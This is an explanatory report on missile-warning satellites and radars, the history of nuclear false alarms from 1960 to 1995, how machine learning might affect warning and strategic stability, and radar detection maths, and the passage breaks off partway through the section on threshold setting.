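# Machine learning in missile-warning radar and space surveillance, and its effect on nuclear stability

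## How missile warning and space surveillance work

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, ground radars and command centres that a government uses to detect incoming ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts in an arc through space for most of its path. Ground-based early-warning radars can detect and track missiles at ranges of thousands of kilometres. Many of them also track satellites and debris. This is part of space situational awareness, which means knowing what is in orbit, where it is going and what it is doing. US forces now call this space domain awareness.

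Missile warning and space surveillance both depend on picking faint signals out of noise and deciding what caused them. Engineers in many fields now use machine learning for such work, fitting a program's behaviour to example data instead of writing its rules by hand. In missile warning, a false alarm, meaning a report of a missile or attack that is not there, could lead a president to fire nuclear weapons at a country that has not attacked. A missed detection could leave a government unaware of a real attack until the first warheads explode.

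### From launch to impact

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, estimated minute by minute what would happen if Russia fired an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. His figures are one specialist's unofficial reconstruction, but few public accounts are as detailed.

Within about a minute of launch, an infrared satellite detects the plume of the missile's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately relays the data to warning teams at several command posts. By the fourth minute, those teams must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and start calling advisers into a conference between the fourth and ninth minutes. Ground radars detect the missile between the tenth and fifteenth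 minutes, and computers then refine their predictions of where the warheads will land. The first warheads detonate 27 to 30 minutes after launch.

Radars detect a missile later than satellites do because of the Earth's curvature. A satellite looks down on the launch site, while a radar's beam travels in a straight line and the Earth curves away beneath it. If one ignores the bending of radio waves in the atmosphere, an object at height *h* clears a radar's horizon at a ground distance of *R* · arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. That distance is roughly 1,600 km for a missile 200 km up and 3,400 km for one 1,000 km up. A missile that has just burned out over central Russia is therefore still hidden from a radar in Greenland or Alaska, and it has to climb and travel for some minutes more before the radar can detect it. The radar then builds a track,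 a series of detections judged to come from one object, and a computer can work out the rest of the arc from the object's position and speed.

A submarine can fire from much closer. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, estimates that a missile launched from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near US shores in perhaps half that time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, also puts the flight of a land-based missile at under 30 minutes. If the first assessment of a submarine launch still took four minutes, about eleven minutes would remain before impact. Cruise missiles, which fly low under their own power, are even harder to detect. Blair thinks stealthy ones fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

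Several layers of people stand between the sensors and the president. In the United States, the Space Force runs the satellites and radars. Under Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the squadrons report to missile warning centres and to the command centre of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command. Staff there turn the reports into a threat assessment for the president, the defence secretary, the Canadian prime minister and military commanders.

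### Three roles and a rate that never reaches zero

An unusually detailed public account of how these centres work is Strategic Instruction 534-16 (SI 534-16), which US Strategic Command, the command responsible for US nuclear forces, issued on 26 September 2011. In 2018 it released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research group. Hayes (2026), who directs the institute, analyses the 111-page document and quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation.) He notes that a later instruction may have superseded this one and that the military may have modernised much of the equipment, but he considers the basic design as relevant now as it was in 2011. At least one detail is out of date. In 2011 the radars in Alaska and on Cape Cod were of an older type than those at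 three other sites, but by 2022 Space Operations Command listed the upgraded type at all five.

In SI 534-16, Strategic Command divides warning into three roles:

- Detection is the identification of an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against a background of noise. The command names aurora, solar glare and interference as sources of noise, and adds the known population of satellites to the things a sensor has to see past.
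- Discrimination is the analysis that separates events threatening the United States and its interests from events that do not, using features such as the launch location and the direction of flight. Missile-defence engineers use the same word for telling warheads from decoys.
- Notification is the delivery of the result to command centres, by computer link or by voice.

Discrimination matters because most launches are harmless to the country watching them. States test missiles, put satellites into orbit and fire short-range weapons at their neighbours. Strategic Command puts scheduled US and Canadian launches in a separate class and sorts them by how likely the sensors are to notice them. A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies.

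The command adds that, for each of the three roles, how well the system can perform is related to the rate of anomalous reports. This relationship can be adjusted, but “the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated”.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a sensor outputs a single number. Noise alone gives values in a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a real launch gives values in the same curve centered on 4. The crew reports a launch whenever the number exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 2, they catch 97.7% of launches, but 2.3% of noise readings also trigger a report. At 3, they catch 84% of launches, and about 0.13% of noise readings trigger a report. At 4, they miss half of all launches, and 0.003% of noise readings still trigger a report. Because the tail of a bell curve never ends, no threshold eliminates false reports unless the crew stops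 reporting launches altogether. At a threshold of 3, a sensor that took a million readings a day would produce about 1,350 false reports daily, so real systems set the threshold much higher and look for several readings that agree.

Better equipment or better processing can improve both the detection rate and the false-report rate at once. If real launches gave values around 6 instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would catch 99.9% of them at the same false-report rate of 0.13%. When someone claims that machine learning reduces false alarms, the question is whether the method separates real launches from noise better, as in this example, or only raises the threshold and so misses more launches.

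### Strategic and theatre warning

How a warning centre should balance speed against certainty depends on what people will do with the report. In SI 534-16, Strategic Command requires warning of an attack on the homeland to be “timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous”, because it sees little room for error. Shorter-range missiles aimed at troops and bases abroad arrive so quickly that regional commanders have adopted what the command calls “assured” warning. Despite the name, crews put the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one, “accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports”.

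Both choices make sense given the consequences of error. A false report of a short-range missile sends soldiers into shelters for a few minutes, while a late report could get them killed. A false report of an intercontinental attack could start a nuclear war, so it is well worth taking a minute or two to check, if enough time remains.

(The vocabulary is a trap here. Strategic Command also uses “strategic warning” for any notice that hostilities may be imminent, whether it comes minutes or days ahead. Nuclear analysts usually keep the term for the longer-range kind and call the detection of missiles already in flight tactical warning. Below, strategic warning means warning of a missile attack on the homeland.)

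Most of the procedural detail that Strategic Command left unredacted concerns theatre missile warning. The command lists several errors a crew can make. A false report announces an event that did not happen or did not meet the release criteria. A mission failure occurs when no operator reports a qualifying missile. In a double release, the crew reports one missile under two track numbers. A crew mistypes an event if, for example, it reports a theatre missile as a strategic one. In peacetime, an operator must take two actions to send a message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or in wartime, the site commander may drop the second action. This can remove the safeguard against accidental reports when commanders are most likely to act on one, though a commander under missile fire would probably accept that risk to save a second.

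Theatre and strategic missile warning share much of their hardware. The same infrared satellites feed both, and one ground station in Colorado sends the two sets of data over separate networks. According to Hayes, the regional commands were loosely linked during the Cold War, and a mistake in one region tended to die out before it reached the centre. He now fears that a regional event could escalate within seconds or minutes and pass into a warning system run from a few central sites. This fear is an impression from a partly redacted 2011 document, and he cites no incident in which a regional event spread this way. But the load on the shared system has grown. He says an uneventful shift at the Colorado base typically involves six to 20 missiles, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars.

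Hayes also objects to the word "unambiguous", which recurs in the instruction. He argues that real information is normally degraded, and that building procedures on the assumption that it is not may be misleading "if not delusional". The objection is reasonable for any single sensor, and Strategic Command acknowledges that anomalous reports will always occur. It therefore requires reports from two different kinds of sensor to agree.

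### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes dual phenomenology as drawing on “two independent information sources using different physical principles”, usually infrared satellites and radar. Space Operations Command gave the reason in 2022, when it told its squadrons that the outputs of the infrared satellites “cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning”.

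Combining infrared satellites with radars reduces false alarms because they rely on different physics and are fooled by different things. An infrared satellite responds to heat and light, so it can pick up sunlight reflected from clouds, a large fire or a jet's afterburner. None of these gives a radar an echo from an object thousands of kilometres away and high above the atmosphere. A radar can mistake a satellite or a patch of aurora for a missile, but neither has a rocket plume. If the mistakes are independent, their chances multiply. With invented numbers, if the satellites and the radars each falsely indicated an attack on one day in a thousand, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years.

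This argument depends on the two feeds failing independently. Suppose that on one day in 100,000 a fault in the computer that combines them put the same false attack on both displays. A false attack would then appear on both displays about once in 250 years, and improving either sensor would hardly change that figure. Any program that reads both feeds and issues one verdict could have such a shared fault, whether or not it uses machine learning.

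Strategic Command grades its ability to confirm an attack by the share of the threat area that each kind of sensor covers. Coverage of 75 per cent or more is green, from 25 per cent up to 75 is yellow, and below 25 is red. For theatre warning, it rates an area green only if the area also has "stereo" coverage, meaning that two infrared satellites view it from different angles. Stereo coverage improves the estimate of a missile's position and helps to identify glare that reaches only one satellite. It is a weaker check than radar because both satellites detect heat.

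Confirmation also takes time. On Blair's timetable, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on options for retaliation at the ninth or tenth minute. Radar, the second sensor, first detects an intercontinental missile between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so the president would hear the options before or just as radar begins to report.

### The same radars watch the satellites

A warhead coasting through space and a satellite in low orbit look much alike to a radar because both are unpowered and follow paths fixed by gravity. The main difference is that the warhead's path meets the ground. The same radar can track both, and a warning crew has to be able to tell them apart, which is why Strategic Command's definition of detection mentions known satellites. An up-to-date catalogue of objects in orbit lets the computer at a warning radar recognise and set aside most of what comes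 over the horizon.

US forces therefore give these radars several missions. SI 534-16 listed warning of an attack on North America as the primary mission of the radars in Alaska and on Cape Cod, and space surveillance as the secondary one. The upgraded radars in Greenland, California and England provided warning, precise tracking for missile defence, and support for space surveillance. Space Operations Command has since described its ground radars as able to follow thousands of objects, threatening and harmless, on ballistic paths and in orbit. Their duties include space object identification, which means working out what a satellite is.

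According to *Early warning*, a reference page updated for 2026, Russia's space-surveillance command also uses early-warning radars to monitor low orbits. It supplements them with dedicated X-band radars in the North Caucasus. For higher orbits, it relies on telescopes, mainly those at a station in Tajikistan that can detect objects up to 40,000 km away.

Because of this overlap, machine-learning methods that engineers develop for cataloguing satellites, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, could be adopted for missile warning, where data are scarcer and mistakes more dangerous. A country that improves its warning radars also improves its view of other countries' satellites, including those used for missile warning.

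### What the United States, Russia and China operate

The United States has the most complete system. It has three groups of infrared satellites: the older Defense Support Program satellites, which began in the 1970s, and two sets of newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites, one in geosynchronous orbit and the other in highly elliptical orbits. Space Operations Command also lists seven ground-based radars. Five are upgraded radars, at Cape Cod, Beale in California, Clear in Alaska, Thule in Greenland, and Fylingdales in England, where British crews run the radar. The sixth, in North Dakota, dates from the Cold War. The seventh, Cobra Dane, is on an island off Alaska. The Congressional Research Service lists Cobra Dane among the warning radars, but Space Operations Command excludes it from the warning mission and uses it for missile defence, space tracking and intelligence.

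The Pentagon's 2026 budget request contained $3.5 billion for missile warning and tracking from space, and assumed a further $9.4 billion from separate legislation. New geosynchronous and polar satellites will replace SBIRS. Lower down, in medium Earth orbit, the Space Force plans a first batch of 12 satellites and has completed the design review for 10 more, as announced in Space Systems Command's *USSF’s Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*. The command wants them partly to track hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre instead of following a predictable arc.

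Russia relies more on its radars. *Early warning* lists eleven operational radars of the modern Voronezh family at eight sites, and several older Soviet types, one of them in Belarus. Some of the listed radars may not be working. Ukrainian drones struck the site at Armavir in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both radars there, and public evidence does not show whether they work again.

Public accounts disagree about how many of Russia's missile-warning satellites still work. Russia has launched six of its current generation, known as Tundra. Four may have been working in January 2026, according to *Early warning*. But NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025), a Ukrainian news report from the end of December, cited Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based expert on Russian nuclear weapons, who concluded from observations of the satellites' orbits that only one still worked.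 A working constellation needs at least four. The higher figure looks doubtful, since it includes Cosmos-2546, which other orbital evidence suggests stopped working in late 2024. If the lower count is right, Russian commanders may often have only radar, so they would learn of a launch later and have no second kind of sensor to check the radar against.

China is building its own missile-warning system. It probably put two more infrared warning satellites into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025, according to a summary of the Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese forces by the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank. Such satellites can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds. The Pentagon says an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes, and that large ground radars can probably supplement it. It links these sensors to a posture it calls early warning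 counterstrike, in which China would fire before the attacker's warheads landed, and believes China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this purpose. In December 2024 Chinese forces launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon took as a sign that they could do the same in a war. These judgements come from a rival's defence ministry, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

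### Stability, and what better processing might do to it

Strategists judge changes in weapons and sensors by their effect on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. The first part, crisis stability, weakens if a government believes that it can destroy the other side's weapons before they are fired, or that it will lose its own unless it fires them now. The second, arms-race stability, weakens if a government concludes that its forces will no longer survive an attack or get through defenses, and buys more to make up for it.

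Missile warning can both strengthen and weaken crisis stability. Missile silos are at known locations, so an attacker might hope to destroy the missiles on the ground. The attacker can't expect this to work if the defender can launch on warning, meaning after sensors detect the attack but before its warheads land. But a false alarm can also lead that defender to start a nuclear war.

In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist at MIT, pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before they were destroyed. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the first warning radars gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice and a rudimentary ability to launch on warning. According to a later Archive collection (2019), a 1968 history by the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based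 missiles, called firing on warning “the best military answer” to Soviet submarine missiles that threatened US silos. Under Presidents Carter and Reagan, officials wrote launch-on-warning and launch-under-attack options into the war plan and into official policy, and some insiders objected.

The Congressional Research Service reports both sides of the continuing debate over the option to launch promptly. Critics say that the time pressure could cause an accidental nuclear war, and point to the false warnings of the Cold War. They argue that without the option, a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait, and that nobody in the current climate would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. They think that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

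One of two opposing claims about better processing of sensor data is that it reduces false alarms and gives leaders more time. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect warning systems to use artificial intelligence (AI) to fuse data from several sensors, which would reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They infer this from Strategic Command's stated priorities and other official documents, and they do not report that anyone has fielded such a system for strategic warning. If such systems worked as expected, confirming a radar track two minutes sooner would give a president two more minutes to decide, and correctly dismissing a glint of sunlight could prevent a crisis.

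One worry is that governments will use better warning to launch faster. A leader who trusts the warning more has less reason to build forces that can survive an attack, and more reason to keep missiles ready to fire on a computer's warning. Early history gives this some support, since US planners developed the means to launch within fifteen minutes once they had that much notice of an attack. Better sensing can also threaten the other side's forces directly. Software that finds a faint missile in radar data may help another program find a mobile launcher in satellite images, or help a missile-defence radar pick out the warheads that survive a first strike. A government that expects its weapons to be found and destroyed has a motive to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons beforehand, even if its opponent wanted the new software only to avoid false alarms.

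## Where past false alarms came from

Better signal processing can prevent a false alarm only if the error arose in the signal. Public information shows where five alarms began: an echo from the Moon in 1960, test data in a US command centre in 1979, a faulty chip in 1980, the Soviet satellite warning system in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. These were rare exceptions, as warning crews dismissed nearly all of the thousands of false indications as routine.

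### Thousands of indications, a few conferences

After two false alerts in June 1980, the chairman of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at ambiguous sensor data. If the commander of NORAD thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders could start protecting their forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

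The senators' figures for eighteen months show how steeply the numbers fell from one level to the next.

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

About one display conference in 26 concerned a possible threat to North America, and there was about one threat assessment conference for every 960 display conferences. Officers also held routine conferences when they moved or reconfigured a sensor, so not all of the routine conferences dealt with false indications.

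The best-known total is 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, which *Let's go No-LOW*, an article about launch on warning, attributes to the Center for Defense Information, a research group. More than 5 per cent, or over 1,000, were serious enough to need a second look. The total averages about 2,600 a year, close to the senators' figures, so it probably includes routine conferences too. Quoted alone, it makes the system seem much closer to disaster than it was. Nobody has published a Soviet equivalent, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), who modelled the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, found limited public data even on the American side.

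There were so many indications because the designers wanted a sensitive system. The satellites compared each flash of heat with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, and some harmless sources looked too similar to ignore. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missing a launch and flooding the crews with indications "a continuing problem". The crews dismissed most indications by checking them against other sensors and against the order in which a real attack would unfold. In June 1978 a computer error at the warning radar in North Dakota set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third that year. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told his superior, the national security adviser, that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start because that radar would be one of the last sensors to detect one.

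*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data to estimate the danger in a crisis. It concluded that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. The estimate depends on that policy and on extrapolating from small alarms to a kind that does not appear in the senators' record. Even so, it shows that routine false alarms could become dangerous if a government no longer waited for the second look.

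### Natural signals: the Moon and the Sun

On 5 October 1960 the new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up strong echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers reported a Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the warning reached NORAD with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers ready on runways, and Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the radars' construction, listening at home as someone described the signals by phone.

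A radar measures distance by timing its echoes, and it can get the distance wrong if an echo returns after the radar has sent its next pulse. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a radar waits long enough between pulses to receive echoes from objects up to 5,000 km away. An echo from the Moon, about 384,400 km away, takes more than two and a half seconds to return, and the radar sends 76 more pulses in that time. If the computer matches the echo to the latest pulse, it places the Moon at 4,400 km, a plausible distance for a missile. Varying the interval between pulses exposes the error. If the radar waits only long enough to cover 4,800 km, the Moon's apparent distance changes to 400 km, while a missile really at 4,400 km still appears there.

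Better processing or a table of the Moon's position could therefore have stopped this alarm. The evidence for the cause is good, because a declassified official history from 1975 mentions "echoes from the moon". The evidence on how far the alarm went is weaker. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), which reproduces part of that history, says only that officers quickly understood the report to be false. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, says NORAD went to its highest alert. None of these accounts says how long the alarm lasted.

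The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellites. According to the AI Incident Database, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that controlled them. In the usual account, the system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. He could not yet confirm this, because missiles so early in flight would still have been below the horizon of Soviet radars. When the missiles should have come into view, the radars detected nothing. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds along a satellite's line of sight.

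Most of this account comes from Petrov and other retired officers, who spoke publicly only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Moscow has not published the logs that would show how far the warning travelled or exactly how long it lasted. The reported cause is plausible, since sunlit clouds are known to cause errors in infrared satellites.

Here too a better processor might have helped. The plume of a real missile climbs and moves downrange for several minutes, while a glint stays in a position set by the angles between Sun, cloud and satellite. A program can calculate where glints are likely at any hour, or compare views from two satellites. But the satellites were new, and the first months of data available to train a machine-learning model might not have included that alignment of Sun and cloud. The model could have classified the glint as a launch with high confidence, because only launches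 looked that bright in its training data.

### Faults inside the computers

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado falsely showed an all-out Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a later National Security Archive collection. The same display appeared at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

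Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that a test attack scenario had entered the live warning display (explanation forwarded by Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within sixty seconds, officers at the other command posts noticed that something was wrong, because some sensors fed their screens directly. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote that the conference had judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes of test data and eight minutes until NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may mark different moments.

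Popular versions differ from Brown's on the cause and on how far the forces reacted. They say somebody loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. According to the Archive, technicians were testing software that simulated an attack, and its output passed into the live display for reasons nobody could establish. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had better information, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter.

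A third story needs even more care. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 a.m., was told of 250 missiles and then 2,200, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned the alarm was false. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and the hour and numbers fit the alarm of the following June at least as well.

That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles, then many more eighteen seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD said it saw nothing. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper for NORAD, lists sudden missile counts such as 200 and 2,000. Its timeline runs for about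 36 minutes, from the first false display to the end of the threat assessment conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat.

Hart and Goldwater traced the error to a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to show that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's analysis computers did not cause the error, and its staff had no display of the outgoing messages at the time. On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

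The June alarms ended because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The evidence on these alarms is the strongest for any of the five incidents, since the Senate inquiry and NORAD's own papers agree on the main facts and engineers observed the fault as it happened. However, the National Security Archive found that Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in later tests.

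Better processing of echoes or infrared signals would not have prevented either alarm, because the sensors had correctly detected no missiles. The repairs were ordinary computer engineering. NORAD built a separate test centre, having asked for the money before the 1979 alarm and been refused. It removed missile counts from the line-check message. It also added error-checking codes to its messages. The sender calculates a number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. A mismatch shows that a digit changed on the way. Under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

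A machine-learning program that received the false data might have made the 1979 alarm worse. No one has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train such a program largely on simulated ones. The false data of 1979 were a simulated attack designed to look real, so the program would probably have identified them as an attack. The 1980 data were easier to reject. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* contrasts the recognisable attack of the first alarm with the seemingly random numbers of the second, which a program could flag as odd.

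Test data caused trouble again four months after the November alarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a memorandum to the defence secretary, describes a trial at a West Coast radar not yet in service, in which the system matched a simulated target to a real one. Even after the repairs, GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 1985 that false events "have not stopped".

### Real objects, wrongly read

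On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the aurora. The rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile on a Russian warning radar, and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes its track as resembling the opening phase of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. The alarm lasted some minutes, until the track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

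The launch and the radar track are certain, but it is harder to judge how dangerous the incident was. The main evidence of danger is Yeltsin's own statement, and Russia has released no record of what its commanders advised. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice did not reach the radar's crew.

American crews had faced the same problem. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one produced an unusual "threat fan", the range of places where a missile might land. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

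While a missile's engines burn, the fan of places it could hit is wide, because its range depends steeply on its final speed. On a round Earth without air, a missile that stops accelerating at 4 km a second can travel at most about 1,900 km, and one that stops at 5 km a second about 3,200 km. Until the engines stop, a radar crew can measure the speed perfectly and still not know which of these places is at risk. Better tracking narrows the fan sooner after burnout, and could have shortened the alarms of 1980 and 1995 by minutes at most. No signal processing can determine a rocket's purpose from its echo, because a research rocket and a missile of similar size and path look alike on radar. In 1995 the Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising.

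Better data can sometimes show that an alert is false. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a submarine launch with a predicted impact. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". An accurate, current catalogue of objects in orbit would have given the computer another explanation for the track. But the General Accounting Office reviewed the alerts and concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that sensors could again report launches wrongly, because nobody can build a system to cover every exception. It judged the computer failures of 1979 and 1980 preventable.

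### Advance notice and shared data

If a sensor can't tell a research rocket from a weapon, the launching country can prevent confusion by telling other countries about the launch in advance. The United States and Russia already had a notification agreement in 1995, but it did not cover a research rocket launched from Norway. Under the agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1988 and Russia inherited, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and gives the planned date, launch area and impact area.

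The agreement has no expiry date. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, but said it would keep sending launch notices. New START expired in February 2026. Neither government has publicly withdrawn from the 1988 agreement, though outsiders can't easily check whether every notice arrives.

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends the idea to more than 140 states, which promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. The code is a political commitment with no means of enforcement, and China, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea remain outside it. Its wording also does not clearly cover a research rocket that goes up and comes straight down, like the one in 1995.

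A more ambitious plan was to share the warning data. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would together monitor launches detected by either country's satellites and radars. A Russian officer with a doubtful track could have asked an American colleague whether US satellites had detected an engine burn. The two governments disagreed over taxes and legal liability, and the centre has never opened. It is unlikely to open given relations since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But Russia may need it more now than in 2000, if the estimate is right that only one of its warning satellites still works.

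Hayes recommends a smaller step that needs no building or live data. Nuclear-armed states would share their procedures for handling warnings, such as how crews report and correct an error. Hayes calls this "a necessary and minimum starting point" for meeting the states' legal duty to avoid nuclear war. Officers who knew how the other side checked an alarm could better judge how it would react to an unexpected launch.

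The five alarms show the limits of launch notices and shared data. A launch notice would not have explained a moonrise, sunlight on clouds or a broken chip, although an open line to the other side's warning officers might have helped in 1983. A notice also works only if it reaches the people watching the screens, which did not happen in 1995. In a severe crisis, a government may not trust a notice, because it knows that an opponent planning a surprise attack could announce the launch as a harmless test.

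## Detecting a missile in radar noise

Before a warning radar can show its crew a track, its signal processor has to pick an echo out of noise. This noise is always present and comes from heat in the receiver's electronics and radio emission from the sky. The echo is faint because the radar's energy spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a warhead's echo is one-sixteenth as strong at 4,000 km as at 2,000 km.

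### From pulse to cell

An echo that arrives a time *t* after the radar sent its pulse comes from an object at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A short pulse fixes the distance precisely but carries little energy, and a long-range radar needs a lot of energy. Engineers therefore use a chirp, a long pulse whose frequency sweeps steadily from one value to another. The receiver then applies a matched filter. It slides a copy of the transmitted pulse along the received signal, multiplies the two sample by sample and adds up the products. Where the copy lines up with an echo, the products reinforce one another, and elsewhere they mostly cancel. If s(k) are the samples of the pulse and x(k) those of the received signal, the output for distance cell i is

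|Σₖ x(i+k) · s̄(k)|² ÷ Σₖ |s(k)|²,

where the bar marks the complex conjugate.

*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (Bauw, 2026) simulates a chirp of 200 samples that lasts 100 microseconds and sweeps through 1 MHz. An unswept pulse of that length could not separate objects less than 15 km apart. With the chirp, a matched filter reduces this limit to 150 m, which is *c* divided by twice the sweep. The filter also adds the 200 samples in step, which multiplies the echo's power by 40,000. The noise adds up at random and its power grows only 200 times, so the ratio of echo to noise improves by a factor of 200. If the noise is purely random and equally strong at all frequencies, no other filter improves this ratio more.

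Because of the Doppler effect, a moving object also shifts the frequency of its echo by twice its speed divided by the wavelength. The upgraded US warning radars transmit at around 435 MHz, a wavelength of about 69 cm, so a warhead approaching at 7 km a second shifts the echo by about 20 kHz. The processor can run the matched filter for many possible shifts and so sort echoes by speed as well as distance. Each combination of direction, distance and speed is called a cell. A chirp shifted in frequency looks like a chirp shifted in time, so the processor can't fully separate speed from distance using one pulse. With Bauw's pulse, the warhead would appear about 300 m from its true position. A second pulse that sweeps the other way gives an error in the opposite direction, and the processor can work out both distance and speed from the pair.

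### Setting the threshold

In a cell that holds only noise, the power after the matched filter follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is *s*, the probability that noise alone exceeds a threshold *T* is

P = exp(−T/s).

For a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the threshold has to be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, times the mean noise.

That works only while the noise stays the same. If interference doubles the noise and the threshold does not move, the exponent halves and the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Radar engineers therefore use a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) rule, which adjusts the threshold to the surrounding noise.

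The most common version, cell-averaging CFAR, estimates the noise from *N* reference cells on either side of the cell under test. It skips a few guard cells right next to it, since the echo may spill into them. It then multiplies the average of the reference cells by a factor

α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

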